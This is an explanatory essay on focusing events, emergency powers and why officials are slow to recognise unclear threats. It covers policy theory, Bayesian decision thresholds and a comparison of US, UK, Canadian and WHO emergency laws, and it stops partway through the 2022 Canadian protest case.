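# Focusing events and the recognition threshold for emergency action

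## What focusing events and emergency powers are

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event, such as an oil spill or a plane crash, that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem. An emergency power is a legal power that lets officials act faster or go further than ordinary law allows. Political scientists have studied focusing events since the 1980s, mainly to explain how new laws come about, while mostly lawyers have studied emergency powers. Both subjects bear on what officials must see and know before they use an emergency power. This is rarely an issue for a hurricane, because everyone can see the storm and nobody disputes what caused the damage. It is harder to settle for a new disease, a contaminated product or a failing AI system, where the first signs may reach only a few people and may have several explanations.

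### Kingdon's focusing event

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy and wanted to explain why some issues gained their attention while others never did. He started from the "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen had published in 1972. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

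Kingdon sorted these elements into three "streams". The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to regard as problems. The policy stream holds the proposals that people have already worked out. The politics stream covers which party holds power, what interest groups want and what elected officials think the public mood is. Each stream runs mostly on its own, and policy can change when someone joins them. Kingdon called the chance to do so a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. The people who try to use the window are "policy entrepreneurs", who typically have long favoured a solution and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

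Focusing events belong to the problem stream. Officials also learn of problems from indicators, such as the unemployment rate, and from feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these often "need a little push" to get attention. According to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), the push he had in mind could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

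Kingdon also held that a disaster has the most effect when it draws on ideas already in circulation or when a similar disaster soon follows. Every mention of air accidents in his transport interviews came in 1979, after a mid-air collision at San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year. A second crash within months makes what could pass for a fluke look like a trend.

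### Birkland's narrower definition

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, wanted a definition of focusing events that would fit different disasters. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *During Disaster*, has five features.

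A focusing event is sudden, so people can put a date to it. It is relatively rare, and Birkland later suggested that events may stop focusing attention if they become frequent. It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one place or one "community of interest", a group that shares something other than location. Kingdon's comparison of aeroplanes and cars illustrates why concentration matters. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but an air crash kills many people in one place at once, while road deaths are spread across the country and over time.

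Birkland's last feature is that policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. The main players in the field cannot control such an event or plan for it as they would for a rally. In Birkland's words, it "muscles its way onto the agenda", often to the dismay of people who would rather keep the matter small. An event lacks this feature if a company or ministry knows about the harm for weeks before anyone else does.

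Birkland dropped the other two kinds of push partly for methodological reasons. Kingdon had built his definition from interviews and had not designed it to be tested. A symbol or a personal experience has no clear time and place, and advocates produce and spread symbols constantly, so a researcher cannot compare the periods before and after. A disaster has a date, a death toll and a repair bill, so Birkland could study which features of an event made attention rise, and by how much.

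COVID-19 exposed a drawback of narrowing the definition. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) describes the pandemic in its abstract as a prime example of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, disagree because experts had expected a pandemic, the disease spread over months, and the harm was not concentrated in one place. They still found that the pandemic had a profound effect on congressional and press attention, so the dispute is largely over what the term should cover. They also concede that the boundary is blurred. The 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic sickened and killed thousands within months, quickly enough for the case counts to affect governments much as a disaster would. Threats that build more slowly, through scattered signs, are called creeping crises, and Birkland's definition deliberately excludes them.

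### Why the events are only "potential"

Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell on the day how much an event will focus attention. Researchers judge that afterwards, from what followed. Birkland has argued that the effects show within about two years, though for some events attention rises and fades quickly and for others the consequences take much longer. Many disasters never set off the kind of mobilisation that Kingdon described. DeLeo and colleagues cite flood research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates.

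Even an event that focuses attention may change no law. The agenda is the set of matters that officials are seriously considering at a given time, and agenda change happens when an event leads a government to explore what it might do. Policy change is the further step of adopting something. American school shootings reliably draw attention, but they can change the agenda far more than they change policy. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and tight school budgets. Congress has little constitutional room to regulate entertainment or run schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. Congress instead enacted harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security.

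The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, by contrast, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Television showed oiled birds and blackened beaches in a place that Americans thought of as untouched. Ten years earlier, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had done no visible damage and, by the accounts Birkland relies on, had killed no one. The nuclear industry could therefore present it as a success for its layers of backup systems. Birkland found that the accident's results were less concrete than the spill's, in a field that was already highly polarised.

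Two cases are too few to show that visible damage produces laws and invisible damage does not, and the politics of the two cases differed. The American nuclear programme was already in decline before the accident, so the accident can explain at most part of that decline. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two political scientists who traced the programme's history, dated the effective end of the civilian nuclear option to 1974, five years before the accident.

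Birkland has since come to doubt his early assumption that a disaster brings causes into focus. He now thinks that an event often increases the number of explanations. One could blame the *Exxon Valdez* spill on weak regulation of tankers, a crew that was inattentive that day, or the country's demand for petroleum, and each cause would need a different remedy. He expects attention to rise after an event, and the range of proposed responses to widen at first, then shrink as time passes and people consider the costs. These are hypotheses in a conference paper that he marked as work in progress, though the cases he gives fit them reasonably well.

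The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the strongest of those counterexamples to the view that governments must understand an event before they respond to it. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, a package of criminal-justice and intelligence measures, within weeks. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004. Congress was able to pass the law knowing only that the country had suffered a terrorist attack, which nobody doubted.

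### Emergency powers

Making a law usually takes time, by design. The Mackinac Center, an American policy think tank, points out that a fast-moving danger might come and go before a legislature could act, even at its quickest. Emergency powers exist so that a government can respond sooner. Most democratic constitutions include some, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. These powers may let a government suspend certain rights, concentrate decisions in the central executive and even delay elections.

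Ordinary statutes grant emergency powers too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), many of the US president's powers are "standby" powers, which the president can use only after formally declaring a national emergency. In 1973, a Senate committee counted about 470 emergency provisions in federal law, most of them standby powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to declare the emergency and name the statutes that the declaration activates, and it gives Congress a procedure for overriding the declaration.

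An early case began in 1792, when people in western Pennsylvania, Virginia and the Carolinas started to resist a federal tax on whiskey by force. Congress passed a law that allowed the president to call out the militia against insurrections, but only after he issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued one in August 1794. When the resistance continued, he took command of the forces that put it down.

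The definition of an emergency is less settled than the procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, an emergency is sudden and of unknown duration, threatens life or well-being, must be perceived by someone, and calls for immediate action. The Service says little about who perceives it beyond asking "Who discerns this phenomenon?" and noting that the Constitution does not always settle the answer. A political scientist who testified to the Senate in 1973 also included perception, describing emergencies as conditions that people "perceived to threaten life or well-being beyond tolerable limits".

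A standby power changes the problem Kingdon described, because the legislature has already taken a proposal out of the policy stream and adopted it, years before any particular crisis. The official who holds the power does not need to find a solution or build a majority for it. Politics still matters, since using the power may be unpopular or fail in court, but more of the difficulty now lies in recognising that the situation is the one the power was meant for.

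For this reason, research on focusing events is an imperfect guide to emergency action. Birkland looks for effects over two years. DeLeo and colleagues tracked attention to infectious diseases in Congress and the *New York Times* by quarter from 1995 to 2020, because policy shifts often take a decade or more to show. An official with an emergency power may have only days or hours to decide. Applying findings about legislatures to such an official is an inference, and some findings probably apply better than others. Sudden, concentrated harm ought to help a health minister decide, as it helps a legislature. Simultaneous public knowledge may matter less, because a minister can act on a confidential report. Emergency action also does not require a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since governments around the world declared emergencies over COVID-19, which does not meet his definition.

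### Recognition, visibility and attribution

Five more terms help describe where emergency action stalls. The recognition threshold is the point at which officials who hold an emergency power judge a situation clear and serious enough to use it. Because this is a judgement, two officials with the same legal power and the same facts may have different thresholds. Visibility is how much of a harm people outside the organisation where it arises can see. Attribution is establishing what or who caused the harm. The recognition lag is the time between the first signs of a problem and its correct recognition by people able to act. The decisive period is the time when action can still prevent or reverse the main harm.

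An invented example shows the difference between a focusing event and an emergency power. On the night of 1 March, a valve fails at a chemical plant and solvent starts to seep towards the wells that supply a town of 40,000 people. The solvent will reach the wells on 11 March. The county health officer has an emergency power to close the wells at once, without a hearing.

Suppose an engineer notices a falling tank gauge on 2 March, finds the valve and telephones the officer the same day. Attribution is nearly complete because the cause is known, visibility is close to zero because nobody is ill, and nine days of the decisive period remain. The officer can still hesitate, because closing the wells means cutting off a town's water based on one engineer's groundwater calculation. If the officer's recognition threshold requires sick people, the decisive period will end before the officer acts.

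Suppose that nobody checks the gauge. On 13 March the hospital admits sixty people with dizziness and nausea, and the local news reports it that evening. Visibility is high, but attribution has barely begun. Doctors suspect a virus, then a batch of food from a school kitchen. The officer is convinced that something is badly wrong, but has no more reason to close the wells than to close the school. A laboratory finds the solvent in the water on 19 March, eighteen days after the valve failed and the gauge began to fall. The decisive period lasted ten days, so closing the wells now can only keep more people from drinking the water.

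## Why institutions respond late to unclear problems

The health officer in the solvent example had one problem to watch and could close the wells without anyone's agreement. Most officials watch many possible problems, need other people's consent for any large action, and have colleagues who may disagree about what is happening. Political scientists and crisis researchers have explained the resulting delay in several ways. Decision theory adds a rule for how sure an official should be before acting, but when the signs are weak, an official can follow it correctly and still run out of time.

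### Scarce attention and institutional friction

From the late 1950s, many scholars of public policy held that governments change course in small steps, so that each year's budget adjusts the last. They called this incrementalism. In the same 1993 book that traced the decline of American nuclear power, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed instead that long periods in which policy barely changes are broken by short bursts of rapid change. They called this "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from palaeontology.

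Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, tried to explain how ordinary decisions could add up to that pattern. They started by plotting the yearly percentage changes in each category of US federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003, after inflation. The distribution had a much taller peak than a bell curve, because most categories hardly changed in most years, and much fatter tails, because a few categories grew or shrank enormously. The changes would have formed a bell curve if officials had made small adjustments for many unrelated reasons.

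Jones and Baumgartner attribute late responses to limited attention. Interest groups, think tanks and government agencies all want to be heard, and they usually give officials more information than officials have time to consider. Ideally, officials would weigh every indicator by its relevance and reliability, combine them into an index and respond in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner think that people instead fix on one indicator and neglect the rest, a habit they call "indicator lock". American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, for example, but treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

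Indicator lock does little harm while the neglected indicators stay unimportant. When one of them starts to matter, the gap between the policy and the situation grows unnoticed until officials can no longer ignore it and rush to catch up. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this with five random indicators. The sum of the indicators followed a bell curve when all five had equal weight, but it had the tall peak and fat tails of the budget data when one had 80% of the weight and the others had 5% each.

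Institutions add further delay, which Jones and Baumgartner call friction. Passing a law, for instance, means bargaining with people who can block it. In a second simulation, a government faced a random signal in each of a million periods. It responded in full if the signal was above a threshold. Otherwise it responded partly or not at all, and the unanswered part carried over to the next period. Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 3 and a problem adds 1 unit of pressure each month. The government does nothing for three months and then responds to 4 units at once, which would look like an overreaction to someone who saw only the fourth month's news.

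In that case the government responds late, but its response matches the backlog. An overshoot requires more than a backlog. Jones and Baumgartner suggest that opponents may not bother to block a minor change, will mobilise against a larger one, and may join the bandwagon once action looks inevitable and push for more than the problem warrants. They left this out of their million-period simulation, and they think the omission partly explains why its results were less extreme than the real budgets. The evidence for lateness is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for overshooting.

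Unclear technical problems are especially easy to leave below the threshold. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that a government can handle many issues at once only by leaving most of them to small groups of specialists and interested parties, while its most senior people take up one or a few at a time. Those small groups often keep outsiders away by presenting an issue as dull, technical or already solved. Delegation is mostly sensible, since a president cannot supervise every regulation, but it means the people who see the first signs of trouble may have reasons to keep the matter among themselves.

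The best support for the friction argument comes from comparing stages of government. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) reviews a study of fifteen American data series, ranging from stock-market returns and elections through congressional hearings to laws and budgets. Every series had bursts of change, and the bursts were sharper where collective decisions were harder to reach. Baumgartner and colleagues later found the same ordering in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

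Jones and Baumgartner infer a flaw in decision-making from the shape of a distribution, assuming that the many pressures on a government would add up to a bell curve. That assumption fails if a few events, such as wars, matter far more than everything else, because even a government that responded in exact proportion would then have lumpy budgets. The stock-market and election series had bursts too, so some of the unevenness may arise before officials decide anything. Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin reviewed the wider research programme in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (2015). According to the journal's introduction, *From the Editors*, they argued that punctuated equilibrium is not the most appropriate description of the patterns in the programme's data.

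Scarce attention need not cause delay. Jones and Baumgartner allow that people might instead overreact at once and then calm down, and say they cannot be certain whether this is more common than delay. They are more confident about delay in American institutions, whose designers meant them to be slow.

A standby emergency power removes most of the bargaining, but it does not help an official who is looking at a different indicator notice the problem. In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, it lowers institutional costs but not cognitive costs, which arise because people do not know that they need to make a decision. This extends their model, which they tested on annual budgets, not emergencies.

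### Causal stories

Officials who have noticed a problem may still disagree about what kind of problem it is. The standard account of this is political scientist Deborah Stone's 1989 paper *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. A causal story explains how a harm came about and who is responsible for it. Stone thought people treat a bad condition as a matter for government only when they come to see it as the result of human action, and that political groups compete to supply the causal story.

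Stone sorted causal stories by whether someone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. In an accidental story, nobody did either. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives fires, hurricanes and floods as examples, so this category includes harm from both nature and bad luck. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused the harm. In an inadvertent story, a deliberate act had consequences nobody wanted, including through carelessness. In a mechanical story, the harm came from something that worked as people had set it up to, such as a machine or an organisation following its rules.

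The solvent leak could fit any of the four, depending on why the valve failed:

| Story | Why the valve failed | Who takes the blame | What the story calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A small earthquake cracked it | Nobody | Clean water and aid for the town |
| Mechanical | The control system opened it as programmed | Whoever designed or approved the system | Changes to the same system at other plants |
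| Inadvertent | The company skipped inspections | The company, and perhaps its regulator | Fines and stricter inspections |
| Intentional | Someone opened it on purpose | The culprit | A police investigation and guards at other plants |

Competing stories about the cause can delay a response in two ways. Each story makes a different agency responsible, so while the cause is unclear, every agency has grounds to think the matter belongs to another. The people who would be blamed also have reason to prefer a story in which nobody is at fault. The company in the example would much rather talk about earthquakes than inspections, and it probably knows more about the valve than anyone else.

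Policy can change when people change their explanation of who or what caused a problem. Cairney lists several such shifts that Stone and others described. People came to blame employers rather than workers for workplace accidents, human pollution rather than nature for environmental damage, and car manufacturers as well as careless drivers for road deaths. Policy moved in the same direction each time. The choice of what to measure can have a similar effect. American civil rights policy changed considerably once statistics about an employer's overall selection process could count as evidence of discrimination. Previously, people had to prove that someone intended to discriminate.

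More information does not always settle disputes over what caused a problem. Nobody disputed that the Los Angeles riots of 1992 had happened or where, but commentators variously blamed police racism, weak immigration controls, a breakdown of law and order, the failure of 1960s social programmes, Republican neglect of race relations, and a "poverty of values". By contrast, it was beyond dispute within hours that the attacks of September 11 were deliberate, which may help explain how Congress could pass the Patriot Act so quickly.

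The main difficulty with Stone's account is showing that the story caused the policy change. In Cairney's examples, new studies changed people's beliefs about who was to blame, so better evidence may have changed policy and the story may only have described the change. The changes also took years, and it is not obvious that a contest over blame would delay a decision that officials must make within a week.

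The solvent example suggests that settling the cause of a problem often would not change the response. The officer should close the wells under all four explanations, since none of them makes the water safe to drink. The officer was delayed by a different question, whether the illness came from the water at all. An official can postpone the question of blame if one protective measure works whatever the answer. The cause matters sooner when the possible explanations call for incompatible measures. For instance, shutting down a faulty control system might destroy the evidence that police need to catch a saboteur.

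### Creeping crises

Both accounts so far concern problems whose signs are in one place. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), published in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, is about threats whose signs are scattered. It defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or to the systems that sustain life. Such a threat develops over time and across places, is foreshadowed by smaller events, and receives uneven attention and an inadequate response. The paper's examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change and the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments.

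In their account, the damage a threat could do and the attention people pay to it each develop at their own pace. The potential damage often grows inside a complicated system, where a small fault is hard to see, and then appears in separate incidents. For example, a resistant infection in one hospital looks like a local hygiene problem. The staff deal with it and people stop worrying, but the overuse of antibiotics that produced it continues. Competent handling of each incident can thus hide the larger problem, because it removes the sign that would have drawn attention.

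Another reason institutions respond late is that nobody is responsible for the threat. Boin and colleagues distinguish the specialists who keep known, agreed risks under control from the crisis managers who take over when something has plainly gone wrong. Specialists do not monitor a creeping crisis because it is not yet an agreed risk, and crisis managers do not respond because it is not yet an emergency. Organisations also fail to pass information to the units that need it.

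Politicians have their own reasons to avoid declaring a crisis. Doing so makes them responsible for solving it and invites questions about why nobody acted earlier. If the crisis develops slowly, a leader may expect it to break out under a successor. Boin and colleagues also raise the possibility that people recognise a threat but choose to live with it because they depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars.

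In Jones and Baumgartner's friction model, unanswered pressure builds up until it forces a response. In a creeping crisis, however, the danger can grow while the pressure on officials falls, because each small intervention reduces public concern. Boin and colleagues expect attention to reach a tipping point eventually, but they do not claim to know when, and it may not come during the decisive period. They also suggest that a crisis can keep creeping after people recognise it, because attention fades before the underlying problem does.

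Creeping crises are much easier to identify afterwards, a weakness of the concept that Boin and colleagues partly acknowledge. They note that many possible crises are developing at any time and that many problems solve themselves. People who search for warning signs may be looking for something they have never seen. The definition also includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that officials handled well does not count as a creeping crisis. Research on cases that fit the definition therefore cannot show how often officials notice slow threats in time. Boin and colleagues list the search for successful cases among their open questions, and they present their explanations as starting points for research, not findings.

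They also warn against acting too early. A government that imposes drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain may quickly lose public trust, and the measures may do more harm than the danger itself. They list options ranging from ignoring the threat to monitoring it, containing it, or launching a full crisis response, but give no method for choosing among them.

### How sure officials should be

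Decision theory has a simple rule for this choice. Meteorologists use a version of it to work out, for example, when a forecast of frost justifies protecting a crop. Acting costs a certain amount, C. Doing nothing leads to a larger loss, L, but only if the threat is real, which has probability p. The expected loss from doing nothing is therefore p × L. Acting is worthwhile if C is less than p × L, or equivalently if

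p > C ÷ L.

Suppose closing the town's wells would cost $1 million and prevent $20 million of harm if solvent were on its way. The threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so an officer who followed the rule would close the wells even while believing the water was very probably fine. L is the loss that acting would avoid, which may be less than the total loss. If closing the wells would prevent only half of that $20 million in harm, the threshold would rise to 10%.

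Officials need to know how long the evidence will take to raise their estimate to the probability at which the rule tells them to act. Suppose that they start with a 1% probability that the threat is real, or odds of 1 to 99, and that one sign arrives each week. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the sign is if the threat is real than if it is not. If people complain about the taste of the water in 30% of weeks when it contains solvent and in 10% of other weeks, a complaint has a ratio of 3. Dizziness has many causes, so a cluster of dizzy patients might turn up in 12% of weeks with solvent and 10% of weeks without, which gives a ratio of only 1.2.

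| Signs so far (one a week) | Probability if each sign is 3 times likelier under the threat | Probability if each sign is 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 45% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5.9% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 49% |
| 26 | over 99.9% | 54% |

Officials pass even odds in the fifth week with the stronger signs but need 26 weeks with the weaker ones, although every sign has pointed the same way. If they have only ten weeks and the weaker signs, they must act at a probability of about 6% or not act in time. Under the rule, acting at 6% makes sense only if the loss avoided is at least 17 times the cost of acting. A boil-water notice may pass that test easily, but a measure that closes a city or an industry is much less likely to.

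An official who insists on being more than half sure has in effect decided never to act on the weaker kind of threat. Better evidence would help far more than a slightly lower threshold. One test result with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the officials' probability estimate from 1% to about 50% in a day.

The example does not explain where the 1% starting probability comes from, and past experience can make such an estimate too low. Boin and colleagues mention that the German invasion of 1940 shocked the Dutch despite intelligence warnings, because Germany had let them stay neutral in the First World War. The arithmetic also assumes that people correctly revise their beliefs as weak signs accumulate. Experimenters have tested this assumption directly.

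#### Signs that are not independent

Multiplying the odds each week is correct only if the signs are independent of one another, both when the threat is real and when it is not. If five reports all come from one faulty sensor, they count as a single sign, and the probability is 2.9%, not 71%. Officials who are slow to treat repeated reports as new evidence may therefore be reasoning well.

The opposite error occurs when separate signs reach separate people. Suppose five hospitals each see one independent sign of the stronger kind. Each should put the probability at 2.9% and would be right to do little. Someone with all five reports would put it at 71%. Symptoms are scattered in a similar way in a creeping crisis, and the example suggests that a single office that receives every report could shorten the recognition lag without any new evidence.

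#### Harm that rises while officials wait

The rule compares acting now with never acting. If officials can wait a week without losing anything and will learn something, they should usually wait, even above the threshold. In the ten-week example, all the harm arrives at the end, so they lose nothing by waiting until the last week. Often, though, harm accumulates, and waiting reduces how much of it they can still prevent.

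Suppose that acting costs $1 million, that acting at once would avoid $50 million of harm, and that the signs are the weaker kind. If the avoidable harm stayed at $50 million, the threshold would stay at 2% and officials would pass it in the fourth week. If the avoidable harm falls by $5 million each week, the threshold rises to 3.3% in the fourth week, 5% in the sixth and 10% in the eighth. The probability never reaches it, so officials who applied the rule each week would never act, though each week's decision would look reasonable. With the stronger signs, they would act after the first one. When growing harm makes early action more valuable, as it can in an epidemic, the threshold may fall for a time.

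#### False alarms

If officials always acted at a probability of about 6%, roughly sixteen of every seventeen actions would be unnecessary. The rule counts the direct cost of these actions, but not the chance that people will ignore the next warning or the loss of trust that Boin and colleagues fear.

Officials can count the loss of trust if the threat proves unreal as an extra cost, F, which raises the threshold to (C + F) ÷ (L + F). If closure (C) costs $1 million, avoidable harm (L) is $20 million and the loss of trust is worth another $1 million, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. An officer who put the probability of a real threat at 5.9% after ten weeks should have closed the wells under the first calculation but should leave them open under the second. Nobody can measure F well, so two careful officials could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

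#### Unequal blame

Officials also risk blame that the public does not. An official who cares only about blame, and expects as much for raising a false alarm as for missing a real threat, will wait until the threat is 50% likely to be real. That takes 5 weeks with the stronger signs and 26 with the weaker. To act at a 6% probability, the official would have to expect about sixteen times as much blame for missing the threat as for raising a false alarm.

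The losses from an unnecessary closure are obvious at once, and the people who bear them know which officials to complain to. If a problem does its harm slowly, the blame for missing it may fall on somebody else years later. But Boin and colleagues point out that a long build-up makes it difficult for leaders to argue that they did not see the crisis coming or had no time to act. That should worry an official who expects to be in office when the harm becomes visible much more than one who is about to leave.

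## What emergency laws require before they can be used

An official who wants to act still needs a law that covers the situation. Emergency laws differ in whether harm must already have happened, whether officials must know the cause, and whose judgement counts.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, let the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A declaration under the US National Emergencies Act activates standby powers found throughout federal law. The Stafford Act of 1988 governs federal disaster aid to American states. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. Canada's Emergencies Act, which replaced the War Measures Act in 1988, has separate rules for several types of emergency, two of which appear in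 the table.

| Law and declaration | Must harm have happened? | Must the cause be known? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations: international emergency | No, a risk of spread between countries is enough | No | WHO's Director-General, with expert advice |
| Health Regulations: pandemic emergency | No, but the risk must be high | It must be a communicable disease | WHO's Director-General, with expert advice |
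| US National Emergencies Act | The Act has no test | The Act has no test | The president |
| US Stafford Act: emergency | No, a threat of catastrophe is enough | No | The president, usually after a governor asks |
| US Stafford Act: major disaster | Yes | It must be a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause | The president, after a governor asks |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | No, the emergency may be "about to occur" | No, except for war and terrorism | Ministers |
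| Canada Emergencies Act: public welfare | No, an imminent event is enough | It must fit a list that includes disease, accident and pollution | The federal cabinet |
| Canada Emergencies Act: public order | No, a threat of serious violence is enough | The violence must have a political, religious or ideological aim | The federal cabinet |

### Harm, or a forecast of harm

Of these declarations, only the Stafford Act's "major disaster" requires damage that has already happened. The others can be based on a forecast, though they differ in how strong the forecast must be.

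Under the Health Regulations, an international emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Officials in the country where the event occurs first assess whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Because two of the questions are about risk, a country may have to report an outbreak that has harmed very few people.

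The Director-General decides whether a notified event is an emergency after considering the four questions, the scientific evidence and the advice of an expert committee. The Regulations do not specify how to weigh these, so the same text allowed a late declaration over Ebola in 2014 and a quicker but still disputed one over COVID-19 in 2020.

On 1 June 2024, the World Health Assembly agreed by consensus to amend the International Health Regulations, adding a higher tier of alert called a "pandemic emergency" (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*). To reach this tier, an event must already qualify as an international emergency. The disease must also have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these, and it must require rapid international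 action that involves the whole of government. PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, summarises the tier as covering events that have become a pandemic or are at risk of becoming one. Officials can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before there is a pandemic, but they have to make a case for every condition, and early in an outbreak they may have good evidence for only one or two.

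The Stafford Act requires less evidence of harm for smaller amounts of federal help. The president can declare an "emergency" to avert the threat of a catastrophe, which is how states get federal aid before a hurricane lands. This aid is initially limited to $5 million, though the president can exceed that. A "major disaster" declaration makes much larger programmes available, but the event must already have caused damage severe enough to justify them.

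To judge severity, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) compares the estimated cost of emergency work and repairs to public facilities with the state's population. The indicator was $1 per person in 1999 and has risen with inflation, reaching $1.89 in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $75 million of damage in California and $1.1 million in Wyoming. FEMA also considers other factors, such as insurance and recent disasters, and the president can ignore its recommendation. The Act forbids the government to refuse aid solely because of a formula.

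The indicator works well for storms because engineers can estimate the cost of damaged roads and bridges within weeks. It would work badly for a contaminated medicine that made 5,000 people ill, because it would count little beyond the state's own emergency spending.

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers act if an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The timing words apply to the event, not the damage, so a slow poisoning of a water supply could arguably qualify today even if nobody would fall ill for a year, while a danger that might begin next year would not qualify. Ministers must also be satisfied that the need to act is urgent and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak.

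### When the cause is unknown

An unknown cause counts in favour of reporting an outbreak under the Health Regulations. Their guidance on whether an event is "unusual" gives an unknown agent, source or route of transmission as an example. The drafters seem to have treated ignorance about a disease as a reason for concern, which is sensible because officials cannot rule out the worst explanations.

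Under the UK law, ministers mostly do not need to establish the cause of an emergency, because the law lists harms instead of causes. These include damage to human welfare, which covers life, health, homes and property, supplies of money, food, water, energy and fuel, and communications, transport and health services. If the payment system failed, ministers would not need to know whether a software fault or an attacker was responsible before using the power, though they would need some idea to write useful regulations.

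Under other laws, officials must classify the cause first. A major disaster under the Stafford Act must be a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. Pollution from old pipes is none of these, so Flint, Michigan, got only an emergency declaration for its lead-contaminated water in 2016. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which American presidents use for sanctions, covers threats that come wholly or mostly from outside the United States. A president who does not know where a cyberattack came from would find it hard to claim honestly that it meets this condition.

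Canada's Act requires the most detailed classification of an emergency. Suppose the power fails across several provinces and nobody knows why. If a storm or an accident caused the failure, the cabinet could declare a public welfare emergency. If domestic extremists caused it to achieve a political goal, the cabinet could declare a public order emergency. If a foreign government caused it, the right category might be an international emergency. Each category gives the cabinet different powers. The categories resemble Stone's causal stories, but officials may have to choose one in a legal document while investigators are still working. The cabinet would probably choose public welfare, because "accident" is a broad word, and accept not having the powers meant for dealing with an attacker.

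### Who makes the decision

The National Emergencies Act leaves the decision to declare an emergency to the president alone and does not define an emergency. The U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* provides that a declaration lapses unless the president renews it each year. IEEPA also requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, but the president decides in the first instance whether a threat qualifies.

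Congress has difficulty ending a declared emergency when the president resists. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the southern border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to override him, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. The procedure works when the president does not resist, as in April 2023, when a joint resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency.

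The Stafford Act normally requires two people to recognise the problem. A governor has to find that the situation is beyond what the state and its local governments can handle and ask for help, and then the president has to agree. This stops presidents from imposing aid on states, but a governor who has missed the problem, or would be blamed for it, can delay the request. The president can act without a governor's request only when the emergency is mainly a federal responsibility.

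Britain and Canada rely more on checks after the decision. British emergency regulations expire within 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. Canada's cabinet must consult the provinces, ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and hold a public inquiry afterwards. Anyone affected can also go to court, as several people did in 2022.

### The Canadian courts and the 2022 protests

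In January and February 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked the centre of Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, while others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government used the Emergencies Act for the first time, declaring a public order emergency. It banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze participants' accounts.

The crisis was highly visible, but the courts disputed whether it was the kind that the Act describes. A public order emergency requires a "threat to the security of Canada", a term defined in the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The relevant part of the definition covers the threat or use of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that such a threat exists, that it amounts to a national emergency, and that no other law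 can deal with it.

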